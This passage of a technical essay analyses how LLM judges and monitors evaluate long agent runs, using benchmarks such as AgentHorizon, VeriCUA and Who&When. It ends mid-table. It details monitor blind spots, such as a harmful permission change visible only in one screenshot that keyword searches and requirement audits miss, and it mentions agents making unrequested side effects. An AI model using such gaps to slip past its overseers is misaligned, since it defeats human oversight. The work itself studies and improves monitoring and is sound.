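If a judge wrongly flags a clean segment with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, the rule that any failure fails the run wrongly flags a clean run of $n$ segments with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If one flagged segment is enough to flag a run, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean segments would flag 26% of clean 15-segment runs, the same as if it read a growing transcript 15 times. Judging all 150 steps separately at that error rate would flag 95% of clean runs. To keep the rate for whole runs at 2%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one clean segment in 740, and confirming such a low rate would take thousands of labeled segments.

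The errors probably aren't independent. If a harmless habit of the agent triggers one false alarm, it may trigger others in the same run, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. With 15 segments per run and a 2% false-alarm rate per segment, the share of clean runs with at least one flagged segment must lie between 2%, if the errors always coincide, and 30%, if they never do.

False alarms matter most when real problems are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 runs contain a harmful action, and the segment judge catches 80% of these actions. If its errors are independent, it would flag 8 or 9 of the harmful runs and 23 or 24 of the clean ones, so almost three quarters of the flagged runs would be clean. One remedy is to send each flagged segment to a stronger judge. On average, a clean run has 0.3 falsely flagged segments, so the stronger judge would read only about 11,000 tokens per clean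 run.

Errors on individual criteria compound in the same way and lead to false rejections. If a run must pass all nine criteria and a judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, again independently, the judge rejects 37% of successful runs. A longer rubric can therefore make a judge stricter even if every criterion in it is reasonable.

### How Inspect Scout splits a transcript

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts, and the UK's AI Security Institute explains how to use it in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the institute built it in close cooperation with Meridian Labs. Release notes from Meridian Labs (2026) list automatic splitting of long transcripts as a new feature in March. The documentation, Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, describes the procedure:

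1. If the transcript is too long for the model, the software divides it into segments that each fit within 80% of the available context.
2. The model reads each segment independently and answers the same question about it.
3. A reducer combines the answers. The choices include any, majority, mean, maximum and last, and users can write their own. Another option has a model read the answers and explanations from all the segments and combine them into one result.

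The message numbers continue from one segment to the next, so a person can trace a citation in any answer back to the original message.

On a model with a million-token window, each segment could hold 800,000 tokens, so Scout would leave the invented run whole. On a 200,000-token model, each segment would hold 160,000 tokens, or 42 steps, so Scout would split the run into four segments, with the public folder in the second. By default, splitting therefore solves the capacity problem but does not reduce reading loss in runs that fit. Users can get shorter segments by overriding the window size, and setting it to 47,500 tokens would give segments of about ten steps. However, using more segments produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per segment, four segments wrongly flag 8% of clean runs, compared with 26% for 15 segments.

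The question also has to make sense for a single segment. In the documentation's example, the question is whether the agent failed to complete the task because of a broken environment, and the answers are combined with "any." A judge that reads only an early segment can't know whether the agent eventually failed. Asking whether the segment shows a broken environment would suit the "any" rule better. The cuts should also keep each action together with its result, as STITCH is meant to do in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*.

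### Faults that no single segment shows

In another version of the invented run, the folder stays private, but the agent files an invoice for $1,240 at step 35 and enters it as $1,420 at step 128. The fourth segment shows a correct filing, and the thirteenth shows a plausible number in the right cell. Each judge should pass its segment, but the run should fail because the two amounts don't match.

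A stricter threshold doesn't help here, because judges that see one segment each can't distinguish this run from a clean one. With the error rates above, they would flag 26% of clean runs and the same share of faulty runs like this one.

Judging every pair of segments together would let one judge see both numbers. But 15 segments form 105 pairs, and reading them all takes 8 million tokens, 14 times as many as reading the run once. With a 2% false alarm rate per pair and independent errors, this method would also flag 88% of clean runs.

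The method in *DeFA* is cheaper. The model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of all the others. If $S_j$ is the current segment and $u_i$ is the summary of segment $i$, the input is

$$V_j = (u_1, \ldots, u_{j-1}, S_j, u_{j+1}, \ldots, u_M).$$

With the 400-token summaries from the previous section, each input for the invented run would have 43,600 tokens. The judge of the thirteenth segment could spot the wrong total if the summary of the fourth segment included the amount.

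With the model GLM-5.2, treating each run as one segment lowered DeFA's accuracy at naming the step that caused a failure from 52.7% to 44.6%. In another ablation, the final judge received the same suspicious steps and evidence but not the notes on how an error in one step affected later ones, and accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. These notes therefore mattered at least as much as dividing up the run, which is a reason to pass them to the final judge along with the verdicts.

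A verdict on a step can also change once the judge sees what came next. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), researchers had a judge score actions with only the preceding history visible, then revealed the rest of the run in stages. With the full run visible, an action's rank had moved by 3.30 positions on average. In one run, opening a microwave scored low at first, then 0.66 after the judge saw the agent heat a mug in the next step, and 0.76 with the whole run visible. The judge therefore uses later steps, but its later scores may not be more accurate, because knowing how a run ended can also make an unhelpful action look useful.

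*TRIAGE* (2026) deliberately uses a short window. It classifies the role each action plays in a run, as feedback for training agents, and withholds the final outcome so that the label describes the action rather than the result. It found that longer inputs made the judge less focused on the action's local role. The two studies are compatible because a judge can see what an action did from a short window but needs the later steps to see whether it mattered.

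### OSWorld-Pro's move from many calls to one

*OSWorld-Pro*, from a team at NVIDIA, moved from separate verdicts to a single reading of the whole run. The benchmark, from September 2026, has 305 desktop tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. For every step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours. The labeled runs average 55 steps, and the longest has 149.

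The judge has to produce the same labels. The researchers went through three main designs:

1. **One call per step and subgoal.** Each call shows one step and asks whether the agent is working on one particular subgoal. If so, further calls ask the other three questions. With $k$ steps and $m$ subgoals, the number of calls grows as $k \cdot m$. An average run needs about 500 calls for the initial question alone, though they can all run in parallel.
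2. **One call per step, with memory.** The judge sees the list of subgoals and which ones it assigned to the earlier steps. The number of calls grows only as $k$, but each must wait for the one before it.
3. **One call for the whole run.** The judge receives every step with its screenshot and returns the labels for all of them together.

The judge was given memory because the subgoals come in a fixed order. A step can only continue the current subgoal or move on to the next one, and a judge that sees a step in isolation can't apply this constraint. But sequential calls are slow, and each one mostly reused information from earlier calls. Memory can also spread a mistake, because the prompt forbids returning to an earlier subgoal. If the judge moves on too soon, it may mislabel the steps that follow.

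These are good reasons to use a single call, but the researchers don't compare the accuracy of the three designs, so we don't know whether the single call is more accurate or only more convenient. The comparison looks affordable. Running the brute-force design's initial question on all 305 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest judge they tested, would cost roughly $80 at the prices implied by the published totals.

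The single call uses 144,566 input tokens per task on average. Its requests can reach 500 MB, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or context window. At the average number of tokens per step, even the longest labeled run would take only about 390,000 tokens, so for models with million-token windows, the images were probably a bigger obstacle than the token count.

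The table compares the judges, each at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person who labeled the runs without seeing the original labels. The step scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. The subgoal column gives the share of subgoals whose final status, completed or not, was judged correctly.

| Judge | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Step mean | Subgoal status correct |
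|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second person | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 | 91.2% |

Sol is 13 points behind people on the step mean but only 1.5 points behind on subgoals. The rule for combining verdicts partly explains the smaller gap on subgoals. A subgoal counts as completed if the judge marks it completed at any step, so marking it one step too early doesn't lower the score. Subgoal status also doesn't depend on the progress labels, which Sol often gets wrong. Always answering "completed" would score about 65%, so Sol's 94.1% on subgoals is a strong result.

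The researchers suspect that Sol does badly on feasibility and progress because those labels are more subjective. That can explain only part of the gap, because people agreed well with each other on both, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.87. Sol was also too optimistic, calling the subgoal infeasible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people. Without reasoning, its rate was closer to theirs, at 9.7%.

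The main benchmark score counts a task as passed only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal, and the researchers don't report how often the judge gets that verdict right. If the judge's errors were independent, 94.1% accuracy on individual subgoals would mean that it judged all nine subgoals of a typical task correctly 58% of the time. The same calculation for the second person gives 67%. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, so both figures are likely too low, but high accuracy on individual subgoals doesn't guarantee high accuracy on whole tasks.

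The design also doesn't account for side effects. Making a folder public doesn't complete or undo a subgoal, so the invented run would pass. And since the average run has only about a quarter as many tokens as the invented one, the results don't show how well a single call would judge a run that long.

### Three ways to search for the faulty step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to search a failed run for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, and have 5 to 130 steps.

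- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names the faulty step.
- **Step by step:** the judge goes through the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge reads the log and says which half contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

The table gives the share of runs in which the judge named the exact step. The GPT-4o columns show Zhang and colleagues' results for judges that weren't given the correct answer to the task. The other columns come from the newer tests in *DeFA*, which cover all 184 runs.

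| Search | GPT-4o, algorithm-built teams | GPT-4o, Magentic-One | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All at once | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% | 27.2% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% | 31.5% | 34.8% | 37.5% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that going step by step was best for finding the exact step. The Magentic-One results support this only weakly, because the percentages correspond to about two, five and four correct answers. The newer models did best with binary search. On Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers planted the errors, the same three models scored between 64% and 72% with every method, and reading the log all at once was best or tied for best for each model.

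Each search has a characteristic weakness. Going step by step has the false alarm problem described earlier, because one mistaken flag ends the search. If the judge recognizes the real error with probability $d$ and wrongly flags each earlier step with probability $p$, it finds an error at step $t$ with probability

$$d(1-p)^{t-1}.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $p = 0.02$, that is 83% for an error at step 5 but 26% for one at step 62. This may help explain why this method's accuracy fell especially sharply as logs got longer in Zhang and colleagues' tests. For runs of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

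Binary search can't recover from choosing the wrong half. The invented run would need up to eight choices, and if each were right 90% of the time, a search that needed all eight would succeed 43% of the time. The first choice requires reading the whole log, so it is as prone to reading loss as a single verdict. The search can also separate related evidence. After one cut, the $1,240 invoice and the $1,420 entry would be in different halves, and the judge would no longer see them together.

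Reading the whole log at once used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per run on the Magentic-One logs, compared with 35,000 for binary search and 88,000 for going step by step. It was also best at naming the responsible agent (57%, compared with 44% for binary search and 36% for step by step) and at getting within five steps of the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined two of the methods by having the judge read the whole log to choose the agent, then go step by step through that agent's actions. This raised exact-step accuracy to 12.3% but used 149,000 tokens per run.

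Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* how often a fixed guess is right without reading the run. Always naming the first step is right in 16% of the runs by algorithm-built teams, and always naming the last is right in 12% of the Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o therefore did no better than a fixed guess with most of the methods, and worse with all three on Magentic-One. The best published systems do beat these guesses, reaching 52% and 28% respectively.

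Many failed runs don't contain a faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by customer service agents and looked for an action that had put the goal out of reach. They found such an action in only 66 runs. In the others, the agent had stopped while it could still have succeeded. Searching for the worst segment is the wrong method for such runs, and checking each criterion would show what was missing.

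Giving the judge more chances to search may help most with large logs. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 continues to explore the log after its initial answer. This improved results on the three benchmarks with the largest logs, but Who&When, whose logs are much smaller, showed no similar pattern. However, on two of those three benchmarks, the largest third of the logs showed no gain over the initial answer.

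## Judges that search the record with tools

A tool-using judge starts with little more than the task and requests parts of the stored run as it goes, whereas most of the methods so far fix what the judge will read in advance. It can open the original of any part it has seen only in outline, which a judge reading summaries can't do, and no single call has to hold the whole run. But anything it doesn't open can't affect the verdict, so its choices can lose evidence just as cutting the run in advance can.

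### How a judge searches a stored run

A search usually combines these parts, with the middle three repeating in any order:

1. The judge reads an index with a short entry for each step. In the invented run, the agent's reasoning and actions could serve as the index, at 45,000 tokens.
2. It searches the text of the record for a file name, an amount or an error message, and gets back the steps that contain it.
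3. It opens chosen screenshots or tool outputs, and may enlarge part of an image.
4. It runs code over the logs, for example to add up the invoices or list every command that deleted a file.
5. A stopping rule ends the search. The judge may stop when it has evidence on every criterion, when it has used a set number of calls, or whenever it chooses to answer.

Retrieval can also follow a plan fixed in advance. The software takes each criterion, finds the parts of the run that match it and hands them to the judge, as the Universal Verifier does with screenshots. In a steered search, what the judge has found affects what it requests next. If $g$ is the goal and $x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}$ are the parts of the run it has already seen, its next request is

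$$q_k = \pi(g, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}).$$

With fixed retrieval, the request depends on $g$ alone. The difference matters when the evidence is spread over distant steps. In the version of the invented run where the agent enters a $1,240 invoice as $1,420, a steered judge could see $1,420 in the spreadsheet, search the record for an invoice with that amount, find none and open the invoice itself. Fixed retrieval for the criterion "the totals are right" might return only screenshots of the spreadsheet.

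Searching doesn't necessarily save tokens, because each call usually resends everything the judge has read so far. With an index of $A$ tokens and $n$ items of $b$ tokens each, opened one at a time, the total input is

$$(n+1)A + b\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For the invented run's index and 12 screenshots of 1,500 tokens each, that comes to 702,000 tokens, more than the 570,000 in the whole run. But the longest call has only 63,000 tokens, so the judge is less likely to overlook what it has opened. At GPT-6 Astra's listed prices, input for the search would cost $7.02, compared with $11.40 for the full run in one call. Opening all 12 screenshots together would reduce the total to 108,000 tokens, but the judge would then have to choose them all from the index.

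### The parts of Agent-as-a-Judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of such a judge. Three coding agents attempted 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three of the researchers judged each requirement separately, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The judge originally had eight parts. *Graph* maps the project's files and their dependencies, *locate* picks the files a requirement refers to, and *read* opens them. *Search* finds relevant code snippets, and *retrieve* extracts passages from the trajectory. *Ask* decides whether the agent met the requirement, *memory* stores earlier verdicts, and *planning* chooses the next action. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the consensus on the work of one agent, OpenHands, as the researchers added the parts in order.

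| Parts | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| Ask | 65.0% |
| + graph | 76.0% |
| + read | 82.2% |
| + locate | 90.4% |
| + search | 86.1% |
| + retrieve | 90.2% |
| + planning | 88.5% |
| + memory | 88.0% |

OpenHands met 43% of the requirements, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have scored 57%. Much of the judge's gain over that baseline came from pointing it at the right files. Search made the judge worse, perhaps because the projects had only a few hundred lines of code. Zhuge and colleagues found planning unstable, and they say memory let one wrong verdict lead to others. They kept the graph, locate, read, retrieve and ask components.

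The researchers left out planning and memory, which let earlier findings affect later steps, so the version they kept is close to fixed retrieval. With 2024 models, giving the judge more freedom lowered its agreement. The differences are small, since two percentage points are only seven or eight requirements. The researchers also chose which parts to keep using the same tasks they report results on, which makes the final score a little optimistic.

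The ablation is stronger evidence about searching a project folder than about searching a run. Retrieve is the part that uses the trajectory, and the judge did equally well on OpenHands without it. For the other two agents, access to the trajectory raised agreement from 88.5% to 92.1% and from 83.9% to 86.6%.

A direct judge did worse with the same material. On the work of MetaGPT, the weakest agent, adding the trajectory lowered the judge's agreement with people from 84.2% to 68.9%. The share of requirements it marked as met rose from 19% to 29%, when the consensus was 22%. It may have taken the agent's account of its work as proof. The trajectory helped the direct judge on the other two agents, but it still agreed with people far less often than the tool-using judge. Each judge cost about $30 for the whole benchmark, though the tool-using judge took two hours and the direct judge took 11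 minutes.

### AgentHorizon's paired recordings

AgentHorizon, the October 2026 benchmark, is the most direct comparison between the two kinds of judge on long runs. It has 1,373 judging tasks with a median of 121 steps. To make the tasks, annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. Each recording counts as a success when matched with its own instruction and as a failure when matched with the other. The 425 pairs gave 850 candidate successes and 850 candidate failures. Reviewers kept all the failures but dropped 327 of the successes because of doubts they couldn't resolve, leaving 523.

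The failed runs therefore look as competent and complete as the successful ones. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted about 99% of each group. When it had the instruction and only the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than chance. Replacing the screenshot with the action log raised this to 57.7%. Most of what a judge needs must be in the earlier screenshots. The design leaves out other common failures, such as agents that crash, get stuck or gradually drift from the task.

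Direct judges received the whole run in one call, with the shrunken screenshots described earlier. Tool-using judges received a structured log and a text file with the goal, the actions and a link to each screenshot. They worked inside software built for coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, and their instructions required them to open at least one screenshot. The table covers the 528 tasks in the hard split. Arrows run from the direct judge to the tool-using one, and an asterisk means the direct judge received merged screenshots.

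| Model | Balanced accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% → 80.9% | 56.4% → 71.8% | 80.7% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 77.4% → 77.7% | 70.0% → 65.6% | 84.7% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% → 69.2% | 85.9% → 67.4% | 47.2% → 71.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B* | 77.6% → 70.4% | 93.8% → 75.3% | 61.5% → 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B* | 69.5% → 64.6% | 95.2% → 77.1% | 43.9% → 52.2% |
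| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% → 52.1% | 64.8% → 58.6% | 42.5% → 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% → 46.8% | 63.0% → 61.7% | 57.1% → 31.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% → 49.4% | 44.5% → 70.5% | 48.5% → 28.2% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a lot, made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro and hurt Qwen 3.6 27B. With tools, six of the eight models rejected more failed runs and six accepted fewer successful ones, so tools usually made the judge stricter. Only GPT-5.5 got better at both rejecting failed runs and accepting successful ones. Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers tested only with tools, scored 76.0%.

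### Merged screenshots and the choice of hard items

The two kinds of judge differ in several ways besides their tools. The direct judges marked with an asterisk received the four-screenshot mosaics described earlier, which reduce a 121-step run to 31 images. Lù and colleagues say the merging is for open-weight models, but their results also mark Gemini 3.1 Pro with an asterisk.

The four direct judges that saw merged screenshots scored highest of the nine, which is surprising because merging can only make details harder to see. One of them, the small Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 70.3% and beat GPT-5.5. This may be a coincidence, or models may find 31 images easier to follow than 121. If merging does help, GPT-5.5's 12-point gain is partly due to its direct judge having to read too many separate images. Testing GPT-5.5 as a direct judge on merged screenshots would show how much.

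Image size also differed, because the tool-using judges opened the stored image files, presumably at full resolution, while the direct judges saw only shrunken versions. GPT-5.5 may have gained from being able to read small text. Qwen 3.6 27B lost accuracy despite the same advantage, so searching must have hurt it more than the sharper images helped.

The choice of hard items also affects the comparison. Three open-weight models (Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, Inkling and Kimi K2.7 Code) each judged every item eight times using tools, and an item went into the hard split if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts matched its label. The hard split was therefore selected for items that tool-using judges tend to get wrong, but not for the typical errors of direct judges. This puts tool-using judges at a disadvantage on the hard split and gives them an advantage on the easy one.

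On the easy split, GPT-5.5 also gained, from 84.4% to 92.6%, and Qwen 3.6 27B also lost, from 96.0% to 93.6%. So the selection can't explain the direction of either change, though it may make Qwen's loss look larger and GPT-5.5's gain look smaller on the hard split. Gemini 3.1 Pro's tiny gain on the hard split became a loss of 2.1 points on the easy split, so there's no evidence that tools help that model.

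Selecting items that models get wrong also concentrates any labeling errors in the hard split. Nobody measured how often independent annotators agree on these items, so the highest score a perfect judge could reach is unknown. The selection helps explain how the Gemma models could score below 50%, since many of the items mislead models in the same way. Invalid answers also count as errors. The judges' ranking barely depends on which models are used to select the items. When Lù and colleagues defined the hard split with each of the three models alone, the rankings correlated at 0.96 or higher.

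The program a model runs in can affect its score more than the tools themselves. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. All three Qwen scores are below its score as a direct judge, so one badly chosen program is unlikely to have caused the drop. But a result from one program doesn't show what a model can do with tools in general.

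### How much of the run the judges opened

The judges looked at only a small part of each run. These are averages over all 1,373 tasks, next to accuracy on the hard split:

| Judge with tools | Tool calls | Screenshots opened | Input tokens | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.6 | 11.9 | 514,000 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.2 | 30.2 | 1,393,000 | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 554,000 | 76.0% |
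| Qwen 3.6 27B | 8.1 | 6.0 | 243,000 | 70.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 452,000 | 52.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3 | 1.0 | 102,000 | 46.8% |

GPT-5.5 opened about a tenth of the screenshots in a median run. Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum its instructions allowed, and then guessed. Opening more doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Gemini opened two and a half times as many as GPT-5.5, and Haiku opened slightly more than Opus, without reaching better verdicts. Once a judge has looked at a handful of screenshots, which ones it opens and how it interprets them seem to matter more than how many it opens.

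None of the judges saved tokens by searching. All the shrunken screenshots of a median run take about 28,000 tokens by Anthropic's formula. With tools, GPT-5.5 used 514,000 input tokens per run, at a cost of 40 cents. It made roughly 20 calls per run and averaged about 26,000 input tokens per call, about as many as the direct judge's images take.

The hard items are only slightly longer than the easy ones, with a median of 122 steps compared with 118 and a 90th percentile of 195 compared with 179, so length doesn't seem to be what makes them hard. Lù and colleagues don't report accuracy by length, so we don't know whether tools help more on longer runs, which is the main reason to use them.

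As a judge, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly accepted a run in which a status update also went to a channel for the whole organization. GPT-5.5 rejected that run. Claude Opus 4.7 also rejected a successful run because it incorrectly concluded that a copy of some code was in the program's default folder rather than the one the user had named.

### Checking the end state in AJ-Bench

On AgentHorizon, a judge with tools searches the same record that a direct judge receives. In AJ-Bench, from April 2026, the judge can also check evidence outside the record. Shi and colleagues replay the agent's actions to recreate the files, database or office document the agent left behind, so that the judge can inspect them. For web research tasks, the judge can open the pages that the agent cited. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs.

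Averaged across task types, tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0% to 72.4% and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5% to 77.3%. GPT-5 mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro as a direct judge (75.1%), so the researchers' conclusion that judges with tools beat even the strongest direct judges holds for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5 mini.

F1 also hides which errors the tools prevented. The table gives DeepSeek's error rates without and with tools.

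| Work to judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Files | 49.8% → 49.3% | 30.5% → 8.6% |
| Databases | 69.8% → 56.6% | 11.4% → 6.4% |
| PowerPoint | 11.1% → 11.1% | 54.0% → 20.6% |
| Word | 38.9% → 27.8% | 25.0% → 16.7% |
| Excel | 33.3% → 19.3% | 28.1% → 21.1% |

On file tasks, the judge became much better at recognizing success but still accepted half of the failures. This is roughly what would happen if the judge were searching for confirmation. It can find and accept a correct result, but a missing or extra file is harder to notice than one in the right place.

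Allowing the judge more turns raised its scores, with the largest gains when the limit was low. But failing to use the tools caused at most 22% of DeepSeek's errors on any kind of task. More than three quarters came from misreading what a tool returned or reasoning badly about it.

One case filed under misreading shows how those categories can overlap. An agent had to fix a bug caused by a wrong number in one line of a program, but it changed something else. The judge opened the whole file, including the faulty line, but focused on the part the agent had edited and never checked the number. This was a reading loss, and the agent's edit had determined what the judge examined.

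In another case, the judge confirmed in its reasoning that a required file didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or the software extracted the wrong answer. A stopping rule should leave the judge enough tokens to give its verdict.

### Searching for support and refutation in VeriCUA

A judge that first finds evidence of success may stop there. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, try to prevent this by making the judge look for evidence against success as well. Their system, from October 2026, can inspect a live machine, but it also works on recorded runs:

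1. A model reads the last five screenshots and the log of thoughts and actions, and gives an initial verdict. The system sets this aside and doesn't show it to the later stages.
2. The judge looks over the recording, then writes a rubric of requirements. It drafts three versions and merges them.
3. It starts an audit path. Going forward through the run, it spends up to four tool calls looking for support for the requirements.
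4. Going backward, it spends at least four more calls, or two per mandatory requirement, looking for refutations.
5. It repeats this on up to three paths, but stops after two if they agree on every mandatory requirement. That happens in about two fifths of runs.
6. Fixed rules combine the findings. A requirement counts as met only if every completed path found support, and as unmet only if separate checks refuted it. Otherwise it stays unknown.
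7. The run succeeds if all mandatory requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. If the audit can't settle the matter, the initial verdict stands.

The system also distinguishes evidence of what happened from claims about it. The judge can use an agent's statement that it saved a file to decide where to look, but neither that statement nor a screenshot taken before the action can by itself show that a requirement is met. The judge must cite the check behind each finding, and the software discards citations to checks that never ran.

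The backward search can catch errors that aren't visible at the end of the run. In one phone task, the agent chose a park and gave a convincing answer, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Two of the three simpler judges accepted the run, but VeriCUA rejected it.

Its overall results on recordings are less impressive than such examples suggest. Sun and colleagues report higher balanced accuracy than three other judges on every benchmark they used. But their appendix includes a fourth, a judge from the *OSReward* benchmark that reads the last five screenshots in a single call. These are the balanced accuracies on that benchmark's human-labeled runs:

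| Judge | Hard subset (284 runs) | All 1,019 runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| VeriCUA, Gemini 3 Flash | 68.3% | 86.3% |
| Single call, Gemini 3 Flash | 65.2% | 88.2% |
| Single call, Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 90.0% |

With the same model, searching improved results on hard runs but made them slightly worse over the whole set. A single call to a stronger model did better on both. VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per run, about ten times as many as the three simpler judges combined. For recordings, using a stronger model may therefore be more worthwhile than searching longer, although nobody tested VeriCUA with Opus.

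The audit seems more useful for identifying failed runs with high confidence. The judge initially rejected 625 of the 1,019 runs, and 84% of those had failed. The audit confirmed 179 of those rejections, and 93% of the confirmed runs had failed. This could help someone who needs a small, reliable set of failed runs, but it leaves most of the rejections unconfirmed.

Text also helped VeriCUA settle more cases. On one set of web runs, it could settle 33% from screenshots alone and 75% when it also had accessibility trees, but its overall accuracy was 80.0% either way. A judge can search a tree for a word, but it has to choose which screenshots to open.

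### Why a search would miss step 62

To open the right step, a judge needs a reason to suspect it. In the invented run, a judge with tools would read the task, which mentions invoices and totals, and then the index, where step 62 is a click at a screen position like dozens of others. It would probably open the last view of the folder, the last view of the spreadsheet and a few invoices. These would all be correct, so they would give the judge no reason to open step 62.

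Suppose the judge does check for a permissions change by searching the text for "share," "public" or "access." It finds nothing, because only the screenshots show the change. The judge could mistake the empty result for evidence that nothing happened. If it opened 12 screenshots at random, the average number GPT-5.5 opens, it would have a 15% chance of seeing screenshot 62 or 63. With 30, the chance would be 36%.

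We can split the chance of catching the change into three parts:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{suspect}) \times P(\text{find} \mid \text{suspect}) \times P(\text{recognize} \mid \text{find})$$

If the three factors have made-up values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, multiplying them shows that the judge catches the change about 14% of the time. The first two factors reflect compression loss, and the third reflects reading loss. For a judge that reads the full run directly, the first two are 1, but the third may be much lower because the input is long. If a judge never suspects the change, a stronger model, a sharper image or a closer reading of what it opens won't help.

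VeriCUA's search for refutations wouldn't help either. Its instructions for recordings ask for the task's requirements, and its instructions for live machines forbid adding settings that the task never mentions. It would therefore look for a missing invoice or a wrong total. Since neither exists, two paths would probably agree that the agent met every requirement, and the search would end there. The stopping rule makes this worse, because the judge stops looking sooner when the agent has done the requested work well.

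In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 rejected the run and correctly named a side effect as the reason in only 24.1% of cases with unrequested changes, and no other judge exceeded 12.1%. GPT-5.5 must often have rejected the run but chosen the wrong category. It rejected 271 of the 301 failures in the hard split (90.0%), and 107 of the 301 involved side effects. Even if all 30 failures it accepted were among those 107, it rejected at least 77 of them (72%). Some of these cases are easier than the invented one, because posting a message or publishing text usually leaves words in the action log.

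Human investigators also narrow a large record before they read it. In August 2026, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported on the behavior of about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. According to a copy of the report on beSpacific (2026), three reviewers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused mostly on July 7 to 13. OpenAI had defined that week as the scope of the incident, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). A time window makes the work manageable, but like any fixed rule, it can leave out relevant events, in this case those before or after the window.

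One remedy is to show the judge a small version of every screenshot before it chooses which to open. At 512 by 332 pixels, all 150 screenshots of the invented run take about 34,000 tokens, or 79,000 with the index. Even if small text were illegible, the judge could see an unfamiliar panel over the folder and open step 62 at full resolution. This combines the coverage of a direct judge with the sharp images of a tool-using one.

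A short script could also point the judge to steps it would not otherwise suspect, by listing every click after which the screenshot changed but the page text stayed the same. Step 62 would be on that list, along with some harmless menus and pop-ups. The stopping rule would then require the judge to check every entry before accepting the run. None of these studies tests such a list, and it might be too long to help in a run with many pop-ups.

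## Testing what a compressed record leaves out

If a judge accepts the invented run, the verdict alone doesn't show whether compression loss or reading loss caused the error, and the two need different fixes. For each wrong verdict, an evaluator can usually find the cause by looking for the decisive evidence in the shortened input and then giving the judge only that evidence.

| Decisive evidence in the shortened input | Verdict when the judge gets the evidence directly | Likely cause |
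|---|---|---|
| Missing or distorted | Right | Compression loss |
| Present | Right | Reading loss |
| Either | Still wrong | The judge misunderstands the evidence or applies a different standard from the person who labeled the run |

### The same judge on whole and compressed runs

The most direct test is to have one judge assess the same runs twice, once whole and once compressed. Suppose there are 200 runs, each short enough to fit in the judge's context window, and the judge is right on 160 when it reads them whole and on 150 when it reads them compressed.

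| | Right on the compressed run | Wrong on the compressed run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right on the whole run | 138 | 22 |
| Wrong on the whole run | 12 | 28 |

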